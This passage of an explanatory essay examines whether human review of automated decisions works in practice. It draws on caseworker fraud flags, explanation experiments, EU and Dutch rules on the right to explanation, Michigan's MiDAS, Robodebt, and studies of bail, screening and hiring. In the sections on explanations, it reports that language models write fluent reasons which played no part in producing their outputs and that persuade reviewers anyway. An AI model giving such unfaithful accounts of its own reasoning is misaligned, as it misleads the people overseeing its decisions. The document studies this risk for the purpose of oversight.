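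Barot separates understanding an output from evaluating it. A caseworker understands a score of 82 if she knows the scale and the threshold at which the agency acts. To evaluate it, she has to judge whether 82 is right for this claimant, which would usually mean redoing the calculation. People who can't evaluate an output don't always defer to the system. In a 1999 experiment that Barot describes, people who received reliable marketing forecasts tended to ignore them or make them worse by adjusting them.

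Practice with real outcomes seems to help. Barot also describes experiments in which people studied selected examples of a question-answering model being confidently right, confidently wrong or unsure. They got better at deciding when to leave the answer to the model. A benefits agency could show new caseworkers 20 old flags in the order they arrived and let them find out that about 17 were mistaken.

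### What a refusal will do

How sure a caseworker should be before she refuses depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose she considers it three times as bad to refuse an honest claimant as to pay a fraudulent one. If *p* is the probability of fraud, refusing does less expected harm than paying only when:

*p* × 1 > (1 − *p*) × 3

This means she should refuse only if *p* is above 75 per cent. With a flag alone, *p* is 15 per cent, and with a flag and an unanswered letter it is 42 per cent, so in either case she should find out more before she refuses. If she thought the two mistakes equally bad, the threshold would be 50 per cent, and she still shouldn't refuse in either case.

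The number three in this calculation depends on whether the claimant has savings, whether she is behind with her rent, and how quickly the agency could repay her after a mistake, so a fraud score can't supply it. A caseworker usually can't pay someone who isn't entitled to the benefit just because a refusal would cause hardship. But she may be able to decide which file to open first, or whether payments continue while she checks, and to make either decision sensibly she needs to know when the claimant's rent is due.

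### Do explanations help reviewers spot errors?

Software can give a reason for its flag, for instance that the income mismatch counted most. In theory, the caseworker can then check the reason against the file and notice when it is bad. Experiments published in 2026 give this theory little support.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, recruited 320 people online. Each participant read 20 short descriptions of real people and judged either whether each person earned more than a certain amount or whether each had passed a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, a language model that was right about 67 to 76 per cent of the time. Some saw only the prediction, while others also got an explanation that the model had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

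The explanations did not significantly change how often people decided correctly, but they made people follow the model more, whether it was right or wrong. The more persuasive explanations may also have made it harder to tell right predictions from wrong ones, although this comes from an exploratory analysis. The participants were not professionals and nobody's income depended on their answers, so caseworkers might read more critically. But participants learned after every case whether they had been right, which caseworkers almost never do.

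*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern with advice from a system that analyses several kinds of data. The researchers varied whether participants got one combined piece of advice or separate pieces, and whether the advice included explanations. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. People overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers caution against concluding that explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

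Whether that is an improvement depends on how often the advice is right. If caseworkers behaved like these participants, then without explanations they would confirm 63 of the 90 correct flags and overturn 198 of the 495 wrong ones. With explanations they would confirm 67 and overturn 187. The agency would stop four more fraudsters and refuse 11 more honest claimants. The estimate of 11 is very uncertain, but the example shows why an agency shouldn't count it as a success when caseworkers agree more with software whose flags are mostly wrong.

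Explanations probably fail to expose errors partly because the facts they mention are often true. If the software flags the housing-benefit claim for a £500 mismatch, the caseworker checks the two figures, finds that they differ by £500, and feels more confident in the flag. The error is in the inference that the claimant hid the money. It would help the caseworker more to read that the software can't distinguish back pay from regular wages, because she could then ask whether the £500 was back pay.

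### Explanations written by language models

A language model can write a fluent reason for almost any output, even if that reason played no part in producing it. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a Copenhagen doctoral thesis, distinguishes between explanations that people find plausible, those that are useful to them, and those that are faithful, meaning that they reflect how the model actually reached its output. An explanation can be persuasive without being faithful or useful. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, even the most persuasive explanations didn't make people's decisions more accurate.

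Unfaithful explanations can make a reviewer reject a correct output as well as accept a wrong one. Barot describes a model that diagnosed clinical cases from medical images, sometimes more accurately than doctors, but often misdescribed the images and gave bad reasoning for correct diagnoses. A doctor who spotted the bad reasoning might reasonably have dismissed the correct diagnosis.

The risk is greater when one program produces the score and a language model writes the reasons afterwards, because those reasons may fit the claimant's file and still have no connection to the score. Some reviewers have no explanation at all. Respondents told the Dutch data-protection authority in 2025 that some algorithms were virtually impossible for reviewers to follow, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making*.

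### What the affected person must be told

Caseworkers and the people affected by their decisions use explanations for different purposes. A caseworker has to decide how far to trust a fraud flag, so she needs its error rate and known weaknesses. The claimant already knows whether she committed fraud. She needs to know which facts about her affected the result, so that she can correct or explain them, and what would have changed it.

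Principle 5 of the Montréal Declaration requires AI systems to be intelligible to their creators but doesn't mention the reviewer. Principle 9 partly makes up for this omission, because a reviewer who can't understand an output can hardly base an informed decision on it. Principle 5 also requires a justification in language understood by the people who use the system "or" by those who live with the consequences, so an agency could claim to comply by informing only its own staff.

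The justification must reveal the most important factors behind the decision, in the same form as a human's reasons. If a caseworker refused a claim, people would expect a reason like "Your employer reported £500 more than you declared in March" and would not accept "I scored you 82". A language model can easily produce a reason in the expected form that doesn't reflect the real factors, so revealing those factors matters just as much as the form.

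EU law imposes a similar, binding requirement. The leading judgment is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided in 2025. A mobile phone operator refused a woman, whom the Court calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. When she asked how the agency had reached this result, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information it gave her even suggested that she was creditworthy.

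An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not told CK enough. The city of Vienna had to enforce the ruling but refused, although the company had told her nothing more. She went to a second court, whose expert thought she should receive the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores calculated under the same rule over a year, so that she could check hers.

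The Court of Justice held in February 2025 that an affected person has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a formula nor a description of every step would satisfy this right, because most people couldn't understand them. Even if the calculation is complex, the company must explain which of her data it used and how. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have got the contract if she had lived at her address for two years instead of six months.

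A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against those of the affected person. Because the Court's formula includes the word "actually", a plausible reason from a language model wouldn't meet the standard if that reason played no part in the result.

The judgment concerns solely automated decisions, so it doesn't help a claimant whose file a caseworker has properly considered. The EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation of decisions that rely on the output of high-risk systems, even when a person makes the decision.

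Companies may find it hard to explain a complex model even if they try. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) gave legal experts standard explanations of a credit decision, such as the weight of each factor and similar applicants who got a different result. The experts found the explanations incomplete and hard to understand. The study used only nine questionnaires and six interviews, but a refused applicant would probably struggle more than a legal expert.

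### The Dutch draft on explanation

In draft guidance of 21 April 2026, the Dutch data-protection authority proposed what a sufficient explanation should contain. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), an organisation should always give a general explanation, usually before it decides, of the data it may use and how much each factor counts. On request, it must also explain the individual decision, including the personal data it used and any intermediate scores. Words like "may" and "possibly" are too vague, as an Amsterdam court had already ruled.

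PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) reports examples from the Dutch data protection authority. If a formula sets a house price at €100,000 plus €5,000 per square metre, anyone can see what an extra square metre adds. A refused borrower learns nothing from "You scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1". The authority also cites a Finnish man who asked why software had refused him a loan, and learned that he would have got it if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish. He could change neither, but the explanation showed him that he might have been discriminated against.

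The authority sees no technique yet that explains well enough the decisions of opaque models, in which nobody can trace how the inputs lead to the output. It tells organisations to check, before using such a model, whether they will be able to explain its decisions. Asking a language model to explain itself doesn't count. For example, a model that answers that the square root of 9 is 3 and adds that 3 times 3 is 9 has justified its answer, but hasn't shown how it produced it.

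Mondaq therefore interprets the draft to mean that solely automated decisions by an opaque language model may be "practically impossible" to make lawfully. It replies that the law doesn't require a perfect explanation, and that an organisation can still describe the data, its policies, the model version and the tests it ran. This is a fair point about the law in general, but most of that information concerns the organisation's controls, and CK could have read all of it without learning why she was refused a phone contract.

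An agency could avoid much of the problem by using a language model only to extract figures from payslips, and then applying a published rule to those figures. The claimant could check the figures and read the rule. Alternatively, a caseworker can make the decision herself and explain it, even if nobody can explain the flag that drew her attention to the file. This works only if she has found reasons of her own, because she could not explain a decision based on the flag alone.

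The guidance may still change. The authority said in a notice for a workshop at a conference in May (CPDP, *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*) that it would publish the guidance later in the year. Metro's *Privacywaakhond waarschuwt* (2026) reported in October that the authority had already told the debt-collection industry, after checking 29 agencies, to explain clearly to debtors how it uses algorithms. Some of the agencies' decisions were fully automated, and the authority said that agencies often didn't know which rules applied.

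### Hearing the affected person

The CJEU reasoned in CK's case that people need an explanation mainly so that they can give their point of view and contest the decision. Under the GDPR, they may get that chance only after software has refused them. But the caseworker needs to hear from claimants before she decides, because 495 of the 585 flagged claimants are honest and most of them probably know the innocent explanation. If a phone call takes 12 minutes, she could speak to all 585 in 117 hours, or about three weeks of work.

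The caseworker has to ask the claimant about something specific. A letter saying that her file is "under review" gives the claimant nothing to answer. If the caseworker asks why her employer paid her £500 more in March than she declared, the claimant can reply that it was back pay and enclose the payslip. Giving the claimant a specific explanation is therefore also one of the best ways to inform the caseworker.

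The evidence for hearing people before deciding is mostly indirect. Marusich and colleagues gave their participants a fixed table of facts and nobody to question, so their experiment can't show how much a conversation would have helped. The study of Texas bail rulings is more encouraging, since some rulings that seemed inexplicable depended on details that the database had no field for.

One objection to questioning claimants is that fraudsters can lie, and a question may warn them which records to hide, so a caseworker should ask for documents as well as a story. Another is that confident and educated people may benefit most, as with appeals, so the agency should contact everyone whose claim the software flags without waiting for complaints. PPC Land reports that in a survey of 1,480 Dutch residents published in April 2026, nearly two in five didn't know they could ask for a human to intervene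 in an automated decision.

### Forming a view before seeing the output

Reviewers may follow software partly because they see its answer before forming their own. Barot suggests this based on a study in which doctors received advice labelled as coming from an AI system or a person. The quality of the advice affected their diagnoses whatever the label, so deference to machines may not have been the cause. Barot recommends that reviewers form their own judgment before seeing the system's, or that a person and a system decide separately and a third party settle any disagreement, ideally without knowing which decision came from the system.

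Making a choice before seeing the AI's suggestion only partly protects people from following its mistakes. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants did this and could then change their answer. They switched 48 per cent of the time when they had been wrong and the AI was right, and 34 per cent of the time when they had been right and the AI was wrong. They could evidently tell good suggestions from bad ones to some extent. The figures don't show how they would have done if they had seen the suggestion first.

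Barot adds that people who have already decided may find it hard to change their minds and look only for confirmation. The method probably works best if the caseworker records a provisional view and lists what she is unsure about, so that she can use the software's output to resolve her doubts and not just find that it differs from her view.

Hiding the output is also hard when a caseworker receives only flagged claims, because she knows the software flagged every file she gets. The agency could mix unflagged claims into her queue. Adding 195 of them to the 585 flagged claims would take 39 hours of extra reading, at 12 minutes each. Only about 1 in 940 unflagged claims is fraudulent, so the extra reading would rarely catch fraud, and its benefit would be almost entirely the caseworkers' independence.

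## Does a human final decision improve outcomes?

A caseworker who has time, authority and good information can still make a system's results worse, because she may overturn its correct decisions as well as its mistakes. With *e*, *c* and *f* as in the formula for the override rate (the software's error rate, and the shares of its errors and of its correct outputs that reviewers overturn):

final error rate = *e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *f*

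Suppose the benefits agency's software decides 1,000 claims and gets 100 wrong, so *e* is 10 per cent. If reviewers correct half of those errors, 50 remain. If they also overturn 2 per cent of the 900 correct decisions, they add 18 errors, and the final error rate is 6.8 per cent. If they overturn 20 per cent, they add 180, and the final error rate is 23 per cent, more than twice that of the software alone.

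### When a second opinion helps

Reviewers reduce errors only if *f* is smaller than *e* × *c* ÷ (1 − *e*). That limit falls quickly as software improves. The table assumes that reviewers catch half of the errors.

| Software's error rate | Share of correct decisions that reviewers can spoil before they do net harm |
|---|---|
| 30% | 21% |
| 10% | 5.6% |
| 2% | 1.0% |

A team that corrects half of the errors and wrongly changes 5 per cent of the correct decisions would cut the first system's error rate from 30 to 18.5 per cent. It would barely lower the second system's rate, and it would raise the third's from 2 to 5.9 per cent.

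The formula counts every error equally, which isn't always right. If refusing an honest claimant is three times as bad as paying a fraudulent one, a reviewer who reverses 10 wrongful refusals and wrongly pays 20 fraudsters has done more good than harm, although she has added 10 errors overall.

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what such policies expect of them. He feared that requiring human oversight would make faulty algorithms look legitimate. He wanted agencies to provide evidence that their form of oversight works before they use an algorithm, and to submit that evidence to public scrutiny.

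*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination lost accuracy mainly in tasks that involved a decision. Combining the two improved results when people were better than the AI, but made them worse when the AI was better. The experiments dated from 2020 to 2023, so most tested systems much weaker than today's.

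In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a later review article by three researchers, reports that people find it harder to tell right outputs from wrong ones as systems improve. It gives the example of a hospital where the AI gets 90 per cent of diagnoses right and the doctors get 80 per cent right. If each diagnosis is a yes or a no, and the two make unrelated mistakes, they will disagree about 26 patients in every 100. The AI will be right about 18 of these and the doctor about 8. A doctor who always insists on her own view therefore makes the hospital less accurate than the AI alone. She can make it more accurate only if she has some information or skill that the AI lacks and can use it to pick out disagreements in which she is probably right.

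### Errors that reviewers share with the software

Michigan's unemployment agency provides a rare comparison of decisions made with and without human involvement. From October 2013 to August 2015, it used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud in unemployment claims. According to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020), the system flagged people, sent questionnaires to an online mailbox they may have had no reason to check, and gave them 10 days to answer. They then got a letter charging them with fraud and had 30 days to appeal before the system began to seize their wages and tax refunds. The agency later admitted that most cases ran from start to finish without human review.

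The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reviewed the fraud findings that people had not appealed and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Who made the fraud finding | Findings checked | Share the agency reversed | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

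The better-known figure of 93 per cent comes from an earlier check of about 22,000 cases that the computer had decided alone (Associated Press, 2017). The later review covered nearly twice as many cases, so 85 per cent is the better estimate.

The error rate in the table is about half as high for cases that investigators handled, but the table doesn't show how many errors they caught, because it includes only people the agency penalised and leaves out anyone an investigator cleared. Investigators may have caught most of the errors. If the software's flags were equally bad in both groups, 85 of every 100 would have been wrong, and investigators would have had to clear about 73 of those 85 to bring the share of wrong findings down to 44 per cent. But the agency didn't assign cases to investigators at random. If it sent them the cases with the strongest evidence, they may have caught hardly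 any errors.

Even with an investigator, almost half of the findings were reversed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report on the cases that had involved staff, explains why. In 72 per cent of the reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. If a woman earns $5,200 in the first eight weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other five, her average is $400 a week, so she appears to have worked while claiming. An investigator who checks the arithmetic will get the same average, and can discover the mistake only by asking her employer for weekly figures.

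Some people whose findings the agency reversed had not been harmed by a calculation error. The US Department of Labor had disallowed the averaging, so the agency dropped those cases unless an employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often didn't. In the final review, most of the people the agency cleared of fraud had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to cheat. The software had inferred intent from a mismatch. A human reviewer should be useful for judging intent, provided that she speaks to the claimant.

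Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that the system wrongly accused about 40,000 people, and that some lost their homes or went bankrupt. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of them. Michigan law now forbids a finding of fraud without human verification. The 44 per cent figure suggests that this law will help only if the people who verify a finding use better evidence than the software used.

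Australia's Robodebt scheme made the same mistake on a larger scale. It divided a person's annual income by 26 and treated the result as their income for every fortnight, including those when they had no work. Officials had previously investigated income mismatches, often by asking employers for payslips, but under Robodebt the recipient had to prove the debt wrong. In 2021 a Federal Court judge said the government had unlawfully claimed A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. Spending longer on each notice would have prevented few of these errors if officials had only repeated the division.

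### Errors that reviewers can't or don't look for

The 95 per cent agreement rate for VioGén, the Spanish police's risk score for victims of domestic violence, comes from *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit by Eticas. A longer version of the audit (Eticas, 2024) attributes the figure to a 2014 publication. According to Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy (2025), police switched to a new version, VioGén-2, in October 2024, and a new protocol has applied since July 2025, so the figure is not a reliable description of what officers do now.

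The old figure also needs careful reading. Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, explains that officers could raise the risk level but never lower it, and had to write an extra report to justify the change. It is defensible to treat a score that is too low as the worse error, since a woman who gets unnecessary protection loses very little. But a 5 per cent override rate is a share of all cases, including those already at the top level, which officers could not raise, and those whose scores were not too low, which they had no reason to raise.

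It is hard to establish whether officers missed many such scores. Eticas counts 71 women murdered between 2003 and 2021 who had reported their attacker without receiving a risk level that entitled them to police protection. VioGén started only in 2007, so the count includes four years in which the system didn't exist. Martínez Garay (2025), in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, is more favourable to the system, reporting that the great majority of women whom it rates as low risk suffer no further attack. Many of those it rates as high risk are not attacked again either, but this may be partly because the police protected them. She also warns that such murders are so rare that no system could predict them all.

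Catalonia's prisons use another system, RisCanvi, to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend, escape or harm someone. El País (2021) described it as a fairly simple statistical formula with 43 items, which its designers derived from 800 cases. Euronews (2024), citing an audit by Eticas, reported that it affected the cases of about 7,713 people in 2022. Staff change its results in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, according to Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice*.

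A second audit, which Martínez Cristóbal summarises, found that the full version of RisCanvi missed 72 per cent of the prisoners who went on to commit a violent offence. If 100 of 1,000 prisoners were going to commit one, the system would miss 72 of them, and staff would change fewer than 50 results. Even if every change correctly raised a prisoner's risk level, staff would still miss more than 22 of the 100.

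Prison boards and judges, however, make the final decision on leave and parole, and they may release someone with a high score or refuse someone with a low one. Martínez Cristóbal argues that judges defer to the score almost completely, but he cites legal scholarship and doesn't count rulings. The 5 per cent figure can't show whether he is right, because it covers changes to the score rather than decisions that went against it.

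British recruiters can similarly overlook candidates with low scores. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its 2026 findings on recruitment, describes a tool that marks each candidate red, amber or green. A manager is trained to review everyone, but she concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the software alone rejected the red candidates, although the manager clicked the button. It often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to review low scorers at all. It also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 per cent of 1,000 British recruitment professionals said they had automated rejections entirely.

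Suppose 300 people apply and the tool marks 200 of them red, including 20 who would have done the job well. A manager who reads only the green applications can remove weak candidates from the shortlist, so the employer may well hire better people, but she can't hire any of the 20. The employer will notice if it hires someone bad but will never learn that it rejected someone good, so nothing prompts it to look at the red applications. Human review can therefore improve the outcome for the organisation without helping most of the people affected.

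### Do people follow machines too much or too little?

Automation bias, or relying too much on a system, is hard to prove. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that proving it requires knowing what the right decision would have been. Often nobody knows, as when a bank refuses a loan and never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Most good measurements therefore come from experiments in which the researchers know the right answer and make the system give a wrong one.

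Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans with the help of what they believed was an AI system. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80 per cent of the scans correctly when its suggestion was right, but only about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82 to 46 per cent. The researchers had deliberately made some suggestions wrong, and the first ten were all correct, which probably encouraged trust.

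Training in AI doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each taken 20 hours of AI training. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model, which they were free to ignore. Those who received sound advice throughout scored 85 per cent, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases scored 73 per cent. Practice may not help either. In an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, researchers describe their own experiment, in which people didn't learn to disregard an algorithm's poor advice over several rounds, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

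Other experiments suggest the opposite. The largest is *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the European Commission study of hiring and lending that the European Data Protection Supervisor summarised. The researchers first asked 528 people to do timed sums and to decide how much of a small loan to pay back. Then 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each looked at 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to. The professionals earned more when the people they chose performed better. Some decided alone, while others saw a recommendation from one of two AI systems.

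The professionals ignored much of the advice. Even when the system gave one candidate a clearly better grade, they chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time, close to chance. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. Most of the professionals would have earned significantly more if they had always followed the recommendation, but they earned no more with AI than without it.

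The setting may explain part of the difference. These professionals had already written down which kinds of candidate they preferred, so they had a view to defend. They also saw the same six characteristics that the software used. A radiologist who is unsure about a faint shadow has less reason to resist the software's suggestion.

For *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. They found no evidence that people followed an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. These results don't support the claim that officials trust machines unconditionally, for which Martínez Cristóbal cites the paper, but they are compatible with the concern that busy officials follow almost any official-looking advice.

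People correct software best when they have information it lacks. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who answered calls about possible child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A technical fault had produced wrong risk scores for some families. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They had heard the caller's account and could look at the family's records, so they could notice when a score seemed wrong.

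Whether reviewers defer to an automated system depends heavily on their workload, their incentives and what they can see, all of which are controlled by the organisation using the system. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the EU's AI Act for this reason. The Act makes the company that builds a high-risk system responsible for enabling reviewers to stay aware of automation bias, but that company doesn't decide how many cases each reviewer gets.

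### Judges who override bail algorithms

American courts are a good place to measure the effect of discretion, because judges see a risk score and may then depart from it. The effect is still hard to measure. When a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether the defendant would have come to court. Researchers get around this by comparing judges, since courts assign cases to them more or less at random. If a lenient judge and a strict one receive similar defendants, researchers can use the people whom only the lenient judge releases to infer how the strict judge's extra detainees would have behaved.

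Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges seemed to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to overreact less to striking events.

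An average over all the judges would not show this difference. A court with ten such judges could get more accurate decisions by letting only the best one override the algorithm than by letting all of them or none of them do so. But it would need many past cases to identify that judge, and it would have to explain to other defendants why their own judge couldn't override the algorithm after hearing them.

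In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, with a result more favourable to judges. They randomly selected the cases in which the judge would see a risk assessment. Seeing it did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate, but the algorithm alone would generally have made worse decisions than the judge did with or without its help. It would also have imposed bail unnecessarily more often on non-white defendants than on white ones.

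The two studies are compatible. One compared judges with an algorithm in the cases where they overrode it, while the other compared whole sets of decisions, and the courts and algorithms were different. In the formula's terms, the Wisconsin algorithm probably had a high *e*, since it recommended bail for many people who didn't need it, which left judges many errors to correct. Neither study shows whether judges generally improve or worsen decisions based on risk scores, so a legislature would need to test its own algorithm with its own judges.

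### Doctors and AI

Breast screening in Sweden provides the best evidence that AI and people can get better results together. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* the full results of a randomised trial with about 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read each scan without AI, which is the usual practice. In the other, AI rated each scan for risk, and one radiologist read the scans with lower ratings while two read those with the highest.

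Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 per cent less common with AI, though this difference could be due to chance. Interim results had shown that the radiologists had 44 per cent less reading to do.

A radiologist looked at every scan and made the final decision on whether to call the woman back for more tests. The trial's rules made recall the default for the 1 per cent of scans with the highest risk, but a radiologist could still dismiss an obvious false alarm. The arrangement would satisfy the Montréal clause, and it saved labour because the software determined how many people read each scan.

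The trial shows that AI improved the radiologists' work, but not whether the radiologists improved on the AI, because the AI didn't decide alone in any group. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 doctors on written cases, and also tested a chatbot alone. Doctors who could use the chatbot scored 76 per cent, and those who had only the usual reference works scored 74. The chatbot alone scored 16 points more than the doctors without it. The doctors who had it evidently ignored much of its good advice, as the professionals in the European Commission's study did. But someone had already chosen and written down the relevant facts of each case, which is a large part of a doctor's work with real patients.

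Reviewers may also get worse over time. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the change and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall. If the doctors did lose some skill, their catch rate *c* isn't fixed, and an organisation that measures it only when the system is new may rely on an outdated figure for years.

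### Accuracy and fairness

A person can make decisions more accurate but less fair, or the reverse. The European Commission's experiment involved two AI systems, one that used each candidate's gender and nationality and one that didn't, which the researchers call the fair one. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports that the first predicted who would be a good borrower with 91.7 per cent accuracy and the second with 84.5 per cent. Gender and nationality helped the software predict, so reviewers who corrected its discrimination would have made it less accurate. These figures may be too high, because the researchers didn't test the systems on a separate set of people, but the two aims do conflict.

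The professionals didn't correct the discrimination. Those who decided alone slightly favoured women, those who used the fair system favoured neither sex, and those who used the discriminatory system favoured men. The discriminatory system also made people more likely to choose Germans over Italians. The researchers had warned that relying on this system might lead to discrimination, but participants still followed it as often as the fair one.

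The following example shows how people could mostly ignore the advice and still absorb its bias. Suppose a man and a woman compete for each of 1,000 jobs, the software recommends the man for 800 of them, and reviewers follow its recommendation 55 per cent of the time. Men then get 440 of those 800 jobs and 90 of the other 200, for a total of 530 against 470 for women. Women as a group lose out even though each reviewer disagreed with the software almost half the time.

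The fair system reduced discrimination by gender but not by nationality, and people's own preferences influenced their choices as much with either system as without one. Germans tended to prefer Germans, and Italians tended to prefer Italians. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission team behind the study, concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The results support this for reviewers choosing between pairs of strangers on a screen with a few euros at stake, but professionals who will have to work with the person they hire may choose differently. In interviews, participants asked for clearer advice on when to override a system and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

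AI had a much stronger influence in another experiment, *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), which asked 528 people to choose between job candidates. Without AI, or with AI that had no racial preference, they chose candidates of different races equally often. When the AI favoured one group, they chose candidates from that group in up to 90 per cent of cases. Some were influenced even though they thought the AI's advice was poor. The participants had no obvious preference of their own, which may be why they followed the software so much more closely than the European professionals did.

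One popular compromise is to let software handle the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to a person. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Unequal Uncertainty* that this can be unfair too. A lender's model is usually least certain about people on whom it has little data, and these people often belong to groups that lenders turned away in the past. If the lender withholds the model's uncertain predictions and lets a loan officer decide unaided, these applicants wait longer and their outcomes depend more on which officer they get. An applicant like Amina, whose record misleads the software, might welcome this, but someone with little data on record might not.

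Sargeant and colleagues prefer to show the loan officer every prediction, with a warning on the uncertain ones. They think this is safer under British equality law because every applicant goes through the same process, but they don't claim that it leads to better decisions. Nobody can check that when the loan decision is made, because the model and the loan officer are both predicting whether the applicant will repay.

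### Being heard

Some people want a person to decide for reasons that error rates don't measure. Studies reviewed in In-Mind found that people are more comfortable with AI when a human takes part. They expect a person to consider their circumstances and show some empathy, and they think they have a better chance of persuading a person to change a decision. A claimant can value this even if she loses. Suppose an agency rightly refuses two claimants, one by letter and the other after a caseworker has listened to her and answered her questions. The decisions are equally accurate and fair, but the agency has treated the second claimant better.

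Hearing from the person affected often improves accuracy as well. In Michigan's interim review, 15 per cent of the reversals happened because the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. In a further 7.5 per cent, the information was already in the file but had arrived after the decision. In the year to September 2016, administrative judges reversed or modified 41 per cent of the agency decisions, of all kinds, that they heard on appeal. People who appeal tend to have better cases than those who don't, so the figure overstates the agency's general error rate. But the agency itself explained that a hearing often brings out facts it never had.

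A human presence can also give people false reassurance. An article in In-Mind compares two imaginary hospitals that use the same AI, one where the AI decides alone and one where a doctor reviews each treatment plan. Most people would probably trust the second hospital more. But if the doctor approves every plan, the treatment is no better, and patients may be worse off because their trust makes them less likely to ask for a second opinion.

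The same can happen to the housing-benefit claimant. A friendly caseworker phones her, listens for ten minutes as she explains the back pay, and then confirms the refusal because only his manager can change it. He has heard her in a sense, and she may be satisfied and not appeal. An agency that surveyed claimants would record a success. To find out whether the call helped her, it would have to count how often such calls change the decision when the claimant is right.

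## When do time and circumstance excuse the absence of a human decision?

The Montréal clause requires a human decision only "where time and circumstance permit". An organisation might argue that seconds matter, that it has too many cases, or that it can't reach a competent person. Each of these problems can be unavoidable or can result from how many people the organisation chose to employ. One way to tell is to ask whether sensible planning and hiring would have prevented the problem. If so, time and circumstance did permit a human decision.

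### Urgency

A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres a second and needs roughly 14 metres to stop on a dry road once the brakes are applied. If a child steps out 20 metres ahead, a driver who takes one second to react will hit the child. Automatic emergency braking that responds within a third of a second will stop the car in time, and hiring more people would not give a human enough time to do the same.

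Automated defibrillators in railway stations analyse the heart rhythm of someone who has collapsed and work out whether a shock would help. Some models then deliver the shock, while others tell a bystander to press a button. The bystander can't read a heart rhythm, so pressing the button is hardly an informed decision, but she can make sure that nobody is touching the patient.

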